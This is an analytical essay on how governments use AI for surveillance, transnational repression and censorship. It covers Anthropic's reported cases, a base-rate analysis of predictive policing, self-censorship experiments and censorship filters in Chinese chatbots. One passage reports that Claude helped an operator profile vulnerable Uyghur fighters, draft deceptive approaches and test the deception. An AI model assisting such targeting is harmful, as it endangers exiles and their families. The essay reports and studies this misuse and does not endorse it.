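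The contractor's system was similar. It took in foreign news articles, scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official language, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Some of the briefings recommended enforcement action. But the system handled only about 15 to 30 articles a day, sometimes more, which one official could have read in a morning. At that volume, it made clerical work cheaper but didn't provide a new ability to watch millions of people.

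### Pursuing critics abroad

Many of the people in these reports live outside the country whose government was watching them. ECNL (2026), a European legal non-profit, calls it "digital transnational repression" when states or their proxies use technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. Governments also target people abroad by other means. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) cites the research group Freedom House, which counted 48 governments that targeted people in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024.

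Governments have fewer police and informers abroad than at home, so they have more to gain there from software that can search, translate and impersonate. The Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also asked for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and of film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Officials could use such details to photograph participants or harm them.

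The operator who conversed in Syrian Arabic without knowing the language was trying to reach Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. Claude used messages from group chats the operator was monitoring to match identities across platforms and pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. It drafted the approaches, translated replies as they came in and took the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered money for reports on the fighters' units. Claude refused some of his other requests, including help with covert interrogation.

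The operator also noted which targets had relatives in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Only the Chinese security services could use that information to threaten the targets, and they have put pressure on exiles' families before. CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* describes interviews by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists with 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries. The authorities in China had interrogated or intimidated relatives of half of them, often within hours of a protest abroad. AI could help officials identify protesters abroad, but they would still need officers to visit the protesters' families.

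NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reports that a second company, OpenAI, discovered a worldwide campaign against critics of the Communist Party through a Chinese official's use of ChatGPT. Participants in the campaign reportedly tried to impersonate US immigration officers. NTD has ties to Falun Gong and is therefore a party to the dispute, but the finding is OpenAI's. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes the same operation, which OpenAI exposed in February 2026, as a network of hundreds of employees and thousands of bots, so the campaign evidently still needed a lot of people.

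In October, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, analysed Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. They argue that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that governments used to need for repression abroad. According to a summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they also stress how much exile communities reveal through social media, public databases and the websites of their own organisations. A model can combine this information to work out someone's friends, politics and whereabouts. Earlier warnings had mostly inferred such uses from what the technology could do, and the researchers value Anthropic's cases for their operational detail. They add that the cases contain no evidence that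 this surveillance led to a physical attack.

### What one company can see

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, and some of the operators used VPNs to disguise their location and reach it. A security service with a good domestic model has little reason to do this, so we can infer almost nothing about what Russia's security services do from the country's absence from the surveillance chapter. Pundyk and colleagues similarly note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have the same kind of customers but do not report on them in a standard way.

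Anthropic selected the cases for being notable and novel, so they cannot show how common this use is or what a typical case looks like. The company can read a request for a dossier but usually cannot see how the dossier is used. Outsiders cannot check its conclusions about who was behind an account because they do not have the logs. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies, so readers have reason to want independent confirmation. Governments probably use language models for surveillance more widely than these cases show, and most of the unseen use is probably more routine.

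### Models that governments run themselves

China has the most extensive domestic AI surveillance programme. AI Justice Atlas, a mapping project at the University of Oxford, dates the country's use of AI in criminal justice to 2006 and describes a police team called Kunpeng that runs hundreds of AI models to detect fraud, prevent crime and investigate cases. Much of this is ordinary policing, which helps explain why such systems get funding and public support, but officers can use the same tools to investigate petitioners or underground churches.

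*The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that the Chinese authorities use language models and other AI to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to StratNews Global's summary of the findings, AI has entered every stage of criminal justice, from predicting crime to courts and prisons. The authorities also use AI to monitor minority languages, which the OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) classes as a harm already under way rather than a future risk. Officials once had to employ people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan for this work. These employees often belonged to the communities they were watching, so officials might doubt their loyalty.

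In March 2025 the *Guardian* and *+972 Magazine* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence branch, had used intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages to teach its own language model spoken Arabic. Ordinary models learn mainly from published text, which contains little of the dialect people use on the phone. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the military had begun to use it.

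Israel holds competitive elections for its citizens, but Palestinians in the occupied territories cannot vote out the military authorities that intercept their calls, so for them the surveillance resembles that of an autocracy. The case also shows that any technically advanced state with a large archive of intercepts could use the technique.

Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, tried to build an AI surveillance system and failed, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. The FSB commissioned the system, called Pauk ("spider"), from Mikord, a company in Kazan. Pauk was supposed to collect news from Russian and foreign media, combine it with FSB files, identify opposition activists and forecast protests. Mikord could not get the language models to work across two separate networks, one open to the internet and one closed. The FSB suspended the project, and its duty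 officers still write their daily summaries with older tools.

The Chinese contractor automated part of the same job with a commercial chatbot. Pauk had to meet a harder requirement because it handled secret files, but it does not seem to have failed because the models weren't intelligent enough. Mikord had won its contracts through ties to former senior officials. Many autocracies have both corruption and bad procurement, which can leave a government far behind what existing AI would allow.

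### Cameras and arrests

Facial recognition has a much clearer link to arrests than language models do. Moscow police connected the technology to cameras across the city and in the metro. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in 2023 that these cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police also began using the cameras to stop known activists in the metro before they could reach a demonstration.

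Moscow is ahead of the rest of Russia in using AI for surveillance. The national government plans a single platform for the country's 15 million cameras, but according to The Insider, only about 7% of them, or about a million, were connected to AI as of May 2026. Investigators can compare footage from these cameras with records from SORM, the state system that stores calls, texts and phone locations. The Insider reports that software now transcribes the calls as they happen.

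Turkey and Belarus have used recorded footage to find people after protests. When the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, set off demonstrations in 2025, the Turkish security services matched street video to social media profiles. The Insider attributes the detention of about 2,000 protesters and journalists to this method. The Belarusian authorities reviewed video and photographs of the 2020 and 2021 marches, identified people whose faces were blurred or partly covered, and imprisoned some of them years later.

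The ability to identify people later from footage changes the risk of protesting. In 1989 a person in a large crowd could reasonably expect to remain anonymous, because the police could photograph everyone but identify only a few. A protester today has to consider what software the police may have in five years, when the laws may also be harsher. But a regime can use old footage only if the protest doesn't remove it from power.

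### Whether the targets change

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He thinks individual officials and contractors are automating parts of a job that used to take teams of analysts.

Most of the cases support him. China was watching Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong and Hong Kong's democrats long before it had language models, and Iran was watching its minorities and exiled opponents. But Anthropic's investigators can probably spot someone who asks about a famous dissident more easily than someone who sorts the messages of unknown people, so their evidence may lean towards familiar targets. Lakana 360 is a partial exception because it collects data on every mobile user in Mali before anyone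 comes under suspicion, and an officer can later target any of them by typing in a number.

AI surveillance can lead police to suspect more people, as it did in Xinjiang. The regional police began building the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in about 2016, and AI Justice Atlas lists it among China's police AI systems. It combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phone inspections and officials' visits to people's homes. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined the code of the platform's phone app for officers and found that the platform prompted police to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their own front door or had stopped using a smartphone.

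None of these is an act of opposition, and earlier police forces could hardly have noticed them across a whole region. The platform did not save labour, because officers had to follow up its alerts in person while the government was recruiting police by the tens of thousands. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

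## Does mass surveillance work when real opponents are rare?

Most of the 24,412 people whom the Xinjiang platform flagged in a single week were probably no danger to anyone. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous must either flag a great many harmless people or miss the people it is meant to find. Such a system in effect gives each person a score, and officials have to choose the score above which the police take an interest. If they lower this threshold, the police catch more real opponents but also harass more harmless people, who come to resent the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think no improvement in AI will remove it.

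### A million people and ten threats

Suppose a population of a million people includes ten real threats, and a surveillance system is 99% accurate: it flags 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. To find the chance that a flagged person is a threat, take the share of the population who are threats and get flagged, and divide it by the share who get flagged for any reason. If T means "is a threat" and F means "is flagged":

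P(T | F) = P(F | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(F | T) × P(T) + P(F | not T) × P(not T)]

With the numbers above, this is (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999), or about 0.001.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people who have the trait. If one person in 10,000 were a threat, about one in a hundred flagged people would be a threat. If the regime only wanted to know who dislikes it, and a fifth of the population did, 96% of the flags would be correct. But it would then have some 200,000 names per million people, far too many to arrest. Rarity is therefore a problem for finding organisers and plotters, and much less of a problem for measuring discontent.

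An accuracy of 99% is also generous, because a person's future actions are even harder to guess than his opinions.

### Would a second check solve the problem?

The number of false alarms depends on how often the system wrongly flags harmless people, and that rate can fall, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". If the rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, screening a million harmless people would produce 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. A government might get the same improvement from existing models by running a second check on everyone flagged.

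Two checks are independent if a harmless person who fails the first is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the second. If the checks are independent and each is 99% accurate, the number of harmless people who fail every check falls quickly as checks are added.

| Checks passed on to the police | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
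|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

A list on which one name in eleven is a real threat would be very useful to a secret police force, but that ratio assumes the two models make independent errors, and models that read the same messages rarely do. If a man jokes to a friend about blowing up the tax office, both models may flag the joke as a threat. If he shares a phone with his brother, both models will attribute the brother's messages to him.

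Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so using two of the best does not guarantee an independent check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

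These were exam questions, and nobody has published a comparable test on political suspects. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 harmless people would remain on the list and only about one name in 500 would be a threat. If it repeated a tenth of them, about one name in 100 would be.

A more independent check needs different evidence, such as an informer's report, a search of the suspect's home or an interview, and most of this requires officers. A police state may have enough of them. East Germany had about 5,500 secret police officers per million people, so if a system had flagged 10,000 people in every million, each officer would have had about two to investigate. A regime with far fewer officers would struggle, especially if the system produced a new list every week.

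### People adapt, and officials distort the data

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why better AI would not solve the problem. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what the authorities are looking for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person, so a model trained on last month's behaviour predicts this month's poorly. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

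Governments adapt too. A code word that gets past a keyword list may not get past a language model, and the Xinjiang platform treated giving up a smartphone as suspicious. Evasion also has drawbacks for the opposition. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) finds that protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia have responded to surveillance by hiding their identities and splitting into smaller mobilisations. Protest continues in all three countries, but more of it falls to people who can tolerate more risk. A government that cannot identify the organisers may still gain if they can no longer recruit strangers openly.

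The other reason is that officials and suppliers have an interest in distorting the data. Local officials may suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability, or inflate them when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may overstate how reliable they are. The problem predates computers. According to VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, Stalin's secret police were judged, like factory managers, on whether they fulfilled their plans, which were plans for terror. An officer with a quota has little reason to ask whether the people on his list are guilty. Software could make this worse, because a bad guess looks more authoritative as a risk score. Repression also degrades the data because frightened people reveal less for an AI system to learn from, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*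 (2023).

### The Henan bank depositors

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of the dilemma is China's Health Code, a phone-based system that gave each user a green, yellow or red code during the pandemic. People with a red code had to quarantine and could not travel or enter public places. Some got a red code by mistake, for instance because of errors in a phone company's location data, and had no workable way to appeal.

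In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings. When some travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to get their money back or protest, their health codes turned red. Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan* reports that some would-be protesters were taken straight to a quarantine hotel and then put on trains home.

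China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that an official investigation found 1,317 bank customers had received red codes, 871 of whom were outside the province. Two senior local officials had made the decision and asked three other people to carry it out. The authorities dismissed one official from his posts, demoted the other and gave the other three people demerits. Even state media condemned the affair, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Covid-19 health code system is ripe for abuse*. But the official announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the customers' details, as Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, pointed out. Three weeks later, depositors' codes began turning red again, Sixth Tone reported in July 2022, and many turned green as soon as their owners rang the city's hotline.

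Anastasopoulos and Lian see the Health Code as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control at sensitive moments, provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens control and uses propaganda to repair the damage. The central government kept strict pandemic controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them on 7 December 2022, shortly after the White Paper protests. Meanwhile, the police continued to detain protesters.

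This is good evidence that arbitrary digital control can cause a backlash, but weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the Health Code was supposed to predict infection, not dissent. In Henan, officials had a list of the banks' customers and deliberately turned their codes red, so no threshold was involved. They already knew whom they wanted to stop, and the system worked as they intended until the victims complained publicly.

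### Why a regime might tolerate the errors

Some rulers do not mind punishing innocent people. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, model a dictator who has poor information about his enemies. They show that he will knowingly imprison and kill innocent people, because sparing them would mean letting real enemies escape. They compare the model with records of Stalin's three major waves of repression. For such a ruler, a list of suspects might be good enough even if only one in a thousand is a real opponent.

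Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false alarms teach citizens that obedience does not keep them safe. But that depends on how much obedience lowers a person's chance of being flagged, not on the one-in-a-thousand figure. In their example, the system flags 99% of real opponents and 1% of harmless people, so obedience greatly reduces the risk even though nearly everyone flagged is innocent. Citizens would lose this incentive to obey if the system flagged both groups at similar rates, as it might if officials were filling quotas.

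The police can also respond to a flag with something milder than prison, such as a warning call. Ten-minute calls to all 10,000 people would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for two officers at most. A harmless person might be annoyed or frightened by the call, but an organiser would learn that the police had noticed him. Errors matter far less when the response takes little work and is easy to reverse, so a regime could use a low threshold for warnings and a much higher one for arrests.

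The problem of rarity also shrinks when the police begin with known suspects. If 100 of 1,000 known activists are planning a protest, a system with the same 99% accuracy would flag 99 of them and nine who are not. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, which they distinguish from searching millions of ordinary people for unknown threats. Mistakes about identity are also easier to correct than mistakes about intentions. If a camera confuses a commuter with a wanted activist, an officer can check her papers, but no document shows what she plans to do.

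Most of the operations that Anthropic described were of this easier kind. A regime that relies on known suspects may be surprised by people with no record of opposition. The Henan depositors, for example, were ordinary savers until their banks stopped paying. But once they shared a grievance, officials could identify them from a customer list without having to predict anything.

### Fear without accuracy

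Surveillance can also keep people quiet when nobody is watching. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which a guard could see any inmate at any time but the inmates could not tell whether he was looking. Anastasopoulos and Lian accuse regimes of a "panopticon bluff", which means exaggerating what their AI can do so that citizens censor themselves.

In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model dissent under surveillance mathematically. Each person has a desired level of dissent, between 0 and 1, and a level of boldness, which measures how much they value expressing that dissent compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how severely to punish anything beyond that, and how closely to watch. More extreme dissent is easier to notice, so the chance that the authority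 observes an act is ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is the level of surveillance and a is the amount of dissent expressed.

Suppose a person wants to express dissent of 0.5 under an authority that tolerates none and gives every offender a punishment of 1. If surveillance is at 0.5, the authority will notice him with a probability of 0.75, so his expected punishment is 0.75. Speaking out is worth 0.5 times his boldness to him, so he will do it only if his boldness exceeds 1.5. Perfect surveillance raises that threshold to 2. Doubling the punishment while leaving surveillance at 0.5 raises the threshold to 3, so in this case harsher punishment silences more people than better monitoring does.

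Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can silence any population by tolerating no dissent, observing everything and threatening a severe enough punishment. If people believe the threat, the authority never has to carry it out. In simulations, an authority that starts with moderate policies and adjusts them step by step can also move towards this outcome, but a population that keeps speaking out despite early punishments can delay or prevent it.

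In the model, the authority never punishes anyone who stays within its limits, so the model leaves out the false alarms central to the calibration dilemma. Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* adds that the researchers had no data to test it with, because nobody can observe what people would have said without the authority. Experiments can at least show how people react to reminders of surveillance.

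### What the experiments found

In the largest recent experiment in an autocracy, *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) surveyed 5,025 people online in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One group first read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. All three groups then said whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were each justified.

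The reminder of surveillance raised the share who preferred not to answer by 3.3 percentage points on average, but had no effect on a harmless question about working hours. The effect was clearest for the question about protest, where refusals rose from 28.6% to about 32.5%. The promise of privacy made no measurable difference. The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among the rest. This may be because people who know more about politics are more aware of the danger, though Karpa notes that those who didn't follow foreign media refused more often to begin with and so had less room to change.

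Three points is a small effect, but it is only the effect of one more reminder in a country where people already know that the state monitors them. Nearly a third of the control group refused to answer even without the reminder, perhaps partly out of fear. The experiment cannot show how many people would speak freely if the surveillance ended.

*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) compared the effects of digital surveillance and informers in China. More than 500 students at two universities read about digital surveillance, informers or neither, in connection with a campus issue. Reading about either made them less willing to express political views or protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join in. Reading about informers also made students trust each other less and regard the regime as less legitimate. Reading about digital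 surveillance had only a small effect on trust and no statistically significant effect on legitimacy. If this holds more widely, digital surveillance gives a ruler much of the deterrence that the Stasi's informers provided, while making people hate the regime less.

*Knowing Is Disturbing* (Guo and Kostka, 2025) found that this advantage may disappear when surveillance becomes personal. The study asked 4,507 people in China to imagine themselves as a character in a story. In some versions, cameras recorded him in public like everyone else. In others, he discovered that the authorities were recording his own payments, journeys and chats. The personal version reduced support for digital control by about twice as much as the public one. In separate interviews, many people said they barely noticed street cameras, but one called the monitoring of private WeChat conversations disgusting. This suggests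 that a warning call, though easy to make, has a drawback, because it tells a person who had ignored the cameras that the police are watching him in particular.

The effect of repeated reminders of data collection is less clear. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 people in Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks, some of which included news about data collection. After reading such news, participants felt slightly less comfortable sharing opinions (0.17 points on a five-point scale). But those who received more of it overall were not consistently more inhibited. Swiss citizens have little reason to fear arrest for what they say, so the result may not apply to an autocracy.

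Evidence from Hong Kong, where people did have reason to fear arrest, is mixed. Daymude and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users there deleted old posts, restricted their accounts and avoided political subjects after a new national security law. But Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 residents and found no direct effect of the law on political expression on Facebook, according to a summary by Festic and colleagues. Opponents of the government feared the law more, took greater care over their privacy and became more politically active.

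Surveillance seems to make some people more cautious when they know about it, even if it is inaccurate. But the experiments measured people's answers, comfort and intentions, and none observed whether fewer people turned up to a real protest.

### How silence misleads the ruler

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing views one does not privately hold. It helps a ruler by hiding his opponents from each other. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in an office want the ruler gone, and each of the 60 would strike if they expected at least 30 others to join. If they all praise the ruler in public, each may guess that only five colleagues share their view, and nobody strikes. Xu's students behaved similarly when surveillance lowered their estimate of how many others would take part.

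But the ruler hears the same praise, so he cannot easily tell an office where 60 people want him gone from one where five do. He may therefore make concessions too late or trust the wrong people. Ceauşescu, for example, called a rally at which the crowd turned against him. If a protest that the police fail to stop, or some other event, shows everyone how many people oppose the ruler, all 60 may strike at the same time.

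In Guo and Kostka's experiment, respondents were on average 4.9% more positive about the government's real digital policies than about the same kind of control in a story about a character named Xiao Zhang. Some may have hidden their real opinions when asked about the actual government, and others may have persuaded themselves that surveillance in their own lives was acceptable. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

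Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the panopticon bluff to fail when people see the technology make mistakes, as in Henan, or see others defy it, as Iranian women did by going without the hijab despite cameras meant to catch them. They cite 2015 research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. But losing trust in a forecast is different from losing fear of the police, and someone who knows that the cameras often pick out the wrong person might reasonably become more afraid of them.

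A ruler can try to learn what people really think by reading their private messages, where they are more candid than in public. This works best if they do not know about it, because people who know they are being watched may be frightened into silence. But secret surveillance does not frighten anyone. Language models make the messages cheaper to read, but the ruler still has to choose between gathering information and intimidating people.

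## How far can censorship be automated?

Deleting a harmless post does far less damage than arresting a harmless person, so censorship should be easier to automate than the search for dissidents. In China, software already screens online posts first, and human reviewers mostly decide the doubtful cases.

### From word lists to language models

Chinese internet companies are responsible for what their users post. They have to monitor and remove content themselves, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can fine them or shut them down if they fail (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). This work has traditionally required large staffs. Many companies employ thousands of people to do it, and some employ tens of thousands, according to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media.

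A related industry looks for scandals before they spread. In June 2007, the Chinese public learned that a brick-kiln complex in Shanxi province had kept more than 400 workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. Anger spread online faster than officials could suppress it. By 2008, state media, private companies and universities were selling "public opinion monitoring", in which analysts searched the internet for stories that might threaten a client. In 2013, 57% of clients were local governments.

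Early automatic filters compared each message with a list of banned words, and users soon found ways round them. The Insider gives the example of *hexie* ("harmonisation"), which had become a euphemism for censorship. When filters blocked it, people wrote "river crab", which sounds the same in Chinese. They also posted text as upside-down images that older software could not read. Only a human moderator would catch either trick.

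Classifiers improved on lists of banned words. To build one, people label thousands of posts as acceptable or forbidden, and a program learns which words and combinations go with each label. It can then estimate how likely a new post is to be forbidden, even if the post contains no banned word. But it works well only on posts that resemble the labelled ones. A language model depends less on labelled examples, because it can follow plain-language instructions.

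The Insider reports that Chinese systems can now detect sarcasm, read inverted text in blurred images and transcribe voice messages, and that companies therefore no longer need large numbers of moderators. It gives no error rates, and the companies have little reason to publish any, so it is unclear how often these systems miss a joke or a new code word.

### The path of a single post

Suppose a factory worker writes on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, that his employer has not paid anyone for three months and that his colleagues will meet at the gate on Friday. Software scores the post. If the score is very high, the platform can delete the post at once or hide it from everyone but its author. If the score is low, the post stays up. If the score falls in between, a human reviewer makes the final decision, as Law describes.

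China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since July 2026, creates a duty to report content that undermines ethnic unity as well as delete it, according to *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026).

The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on how many posts get a doubtful score. If users write 100 million posts a day and 0.5% of them are doubtful, reviewers have to read 500,000. At 30 seconds each, that is about 4,200 hours of work, or 520 people on eight-hour shifts. If a scandal raised the doubtful share to 5%, the platform would need 5,200 reviewers that day.

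Law thinks unrest could overload the system in this way, especially if a weak economy limits what the government and companies can spend. But a platform that runs short of reviewers can delete everything doubtful. This would remove many harmless posts, but officials would probably tolerate that for a few days if the alternative was a spreading protest.

Automatic censorship also reaches private conversations. In September 2025, a live broadcast of a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The authorities then asked media platforms to retract the video. On Chinese social media, discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, but it never arrived. He could still see it on his computer, but it had vanished from his phone. Another user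 tried the same phrase and found that WeChat blocked it automatically.

Law presents this as an example of censorship by powerful AI systems, but an old-fashioned word list could also block a phrase regardless of who sends it. The incident does show why people remain part of the process even if the software is very good. A conversation about old age is not inherently subversive, and this one had just been broadcast. The platforms' software could identify the subject as forbidden only after someone in authority had decided that it was.

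### The leaked dataset

The best direct evidence that language models are used in this system comes from a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. The dataset is 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 pieces of content, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Most of its articles date from February to December 2024.

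Each article comes with the same instruction, which tells a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. These include culture and sport, but military information, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. The only specific example in any category is the political situation in Taiwan. Under social developments, the China Media Project found a story about a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. When its researcher gave the instruction to Baidu's Ernie Bot, the chatbot replied with a category label in a format that other software could process.

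The stated purpose is to filter information for public opinion monitoring services. Someone could also use the labels to train another model. Global Voices reports that some analysts see the dataset as a sign that AI is replacing thousands of human censors. That goes beyond the instruction, which is only to identify an article's topic. The instruction does not cover whether the article criticises the government or should be deleted, and it applies equally to official announcements and sensational blogs. Even the topics are not always clear, since articles about officials sentenced for corruption ended up in two different categories. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset or establish whether the regulator had chosen the categories.

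The dataset is good evidence that somebody had automated the first sorting of articles, dull work that used to need a lot of staff. It provides little evidence about the harder decisions that follow.

### Censorship inside chatbots

People increasingly ask chatbots for information they would once have looked up on a website. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts compares this to the time when a few television channels supplied most people's news. China can block ChatGPT and then needs to control only a few domestic services.

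China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch, and 238 services did so in 2024. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says that in practice companies must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model writes.

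Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were false. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

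Censored training data is probably not the main cause of these differences. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of information from the Chinese internet, but if that were the main cause, the same model should do much better in English. Models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill does not explain it either. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves that the rules caused the refusals, and that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain why it refused less.

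Users can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing. They can't tell this from a false or evasive answer, which does the most damage to people who know little about the subject and wanted to learn. Censorship can also affect answers to questions unrelated to politics. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong is nearby.

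Companies use other methods besides training to censor their chatbots. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, put 80 sensitive questions to five services in March 2025, in English and in both Chinese scripts, and repeated each question five times. They intercepted the traffic between their browser and each company's server to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen. In one case, Qwen's server answered "Who is the leader of China?" by naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced the answer with a content warning.

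The services had separate filters that could stop a conversation when the user asked a question, after the chatbot had searched the web, or while it was answering. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
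| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five companies operate under the same rules, yet Baidu blocked about 13 times as many questions as Doubao. Each company seems to make its own guess about what will satisfy the regulator. The table leaves out refusals and evasions that come from the model itself, so Doubao may not have answered all the remaining questions frankly.

The filters on questions were very consistent. Four of the services blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both Chinese scripts. The phrase is code for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Code words like this stop working once the censors learn them. The filters on answers were erratic. Counting each service separately, they blocked answers to 349 questions at least once but to only 29 in all five attempts, presumably because a chatbot words its answer differently each time. Ablove and colleagues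 call the methods traditional and dated. Companies that build some of the world's best language models still use these crude filters, probably because they do not trust the models alone to keep them out of trouble with the regulator.

The censorship also affects people outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots using accounts with their location set to New York. When the testers asked questions in simplified Chinese, all three chatbots' answers kept strictly to the Chinese government's official positions.

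Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the company's server filters, but not any censorship trained into the model. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early comparison of four models, treated the copies on the download site Hugging Face as less censored than the versions on Chinese platforms. Pan and Xu queried models through the interface that companies provide for other programs, so their results suggest that some censorship happens outside the chat app. But that interface usually runs on the company's servers too, so their figures do not show exactly what a downloaded copy would refuse. In the interview with Truex, Pan points out that anyone with the weights can retrain or edit a model to remove political restrictions. This takes some skill, and most people in China will use the standard app.

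### The authoritarian data problem

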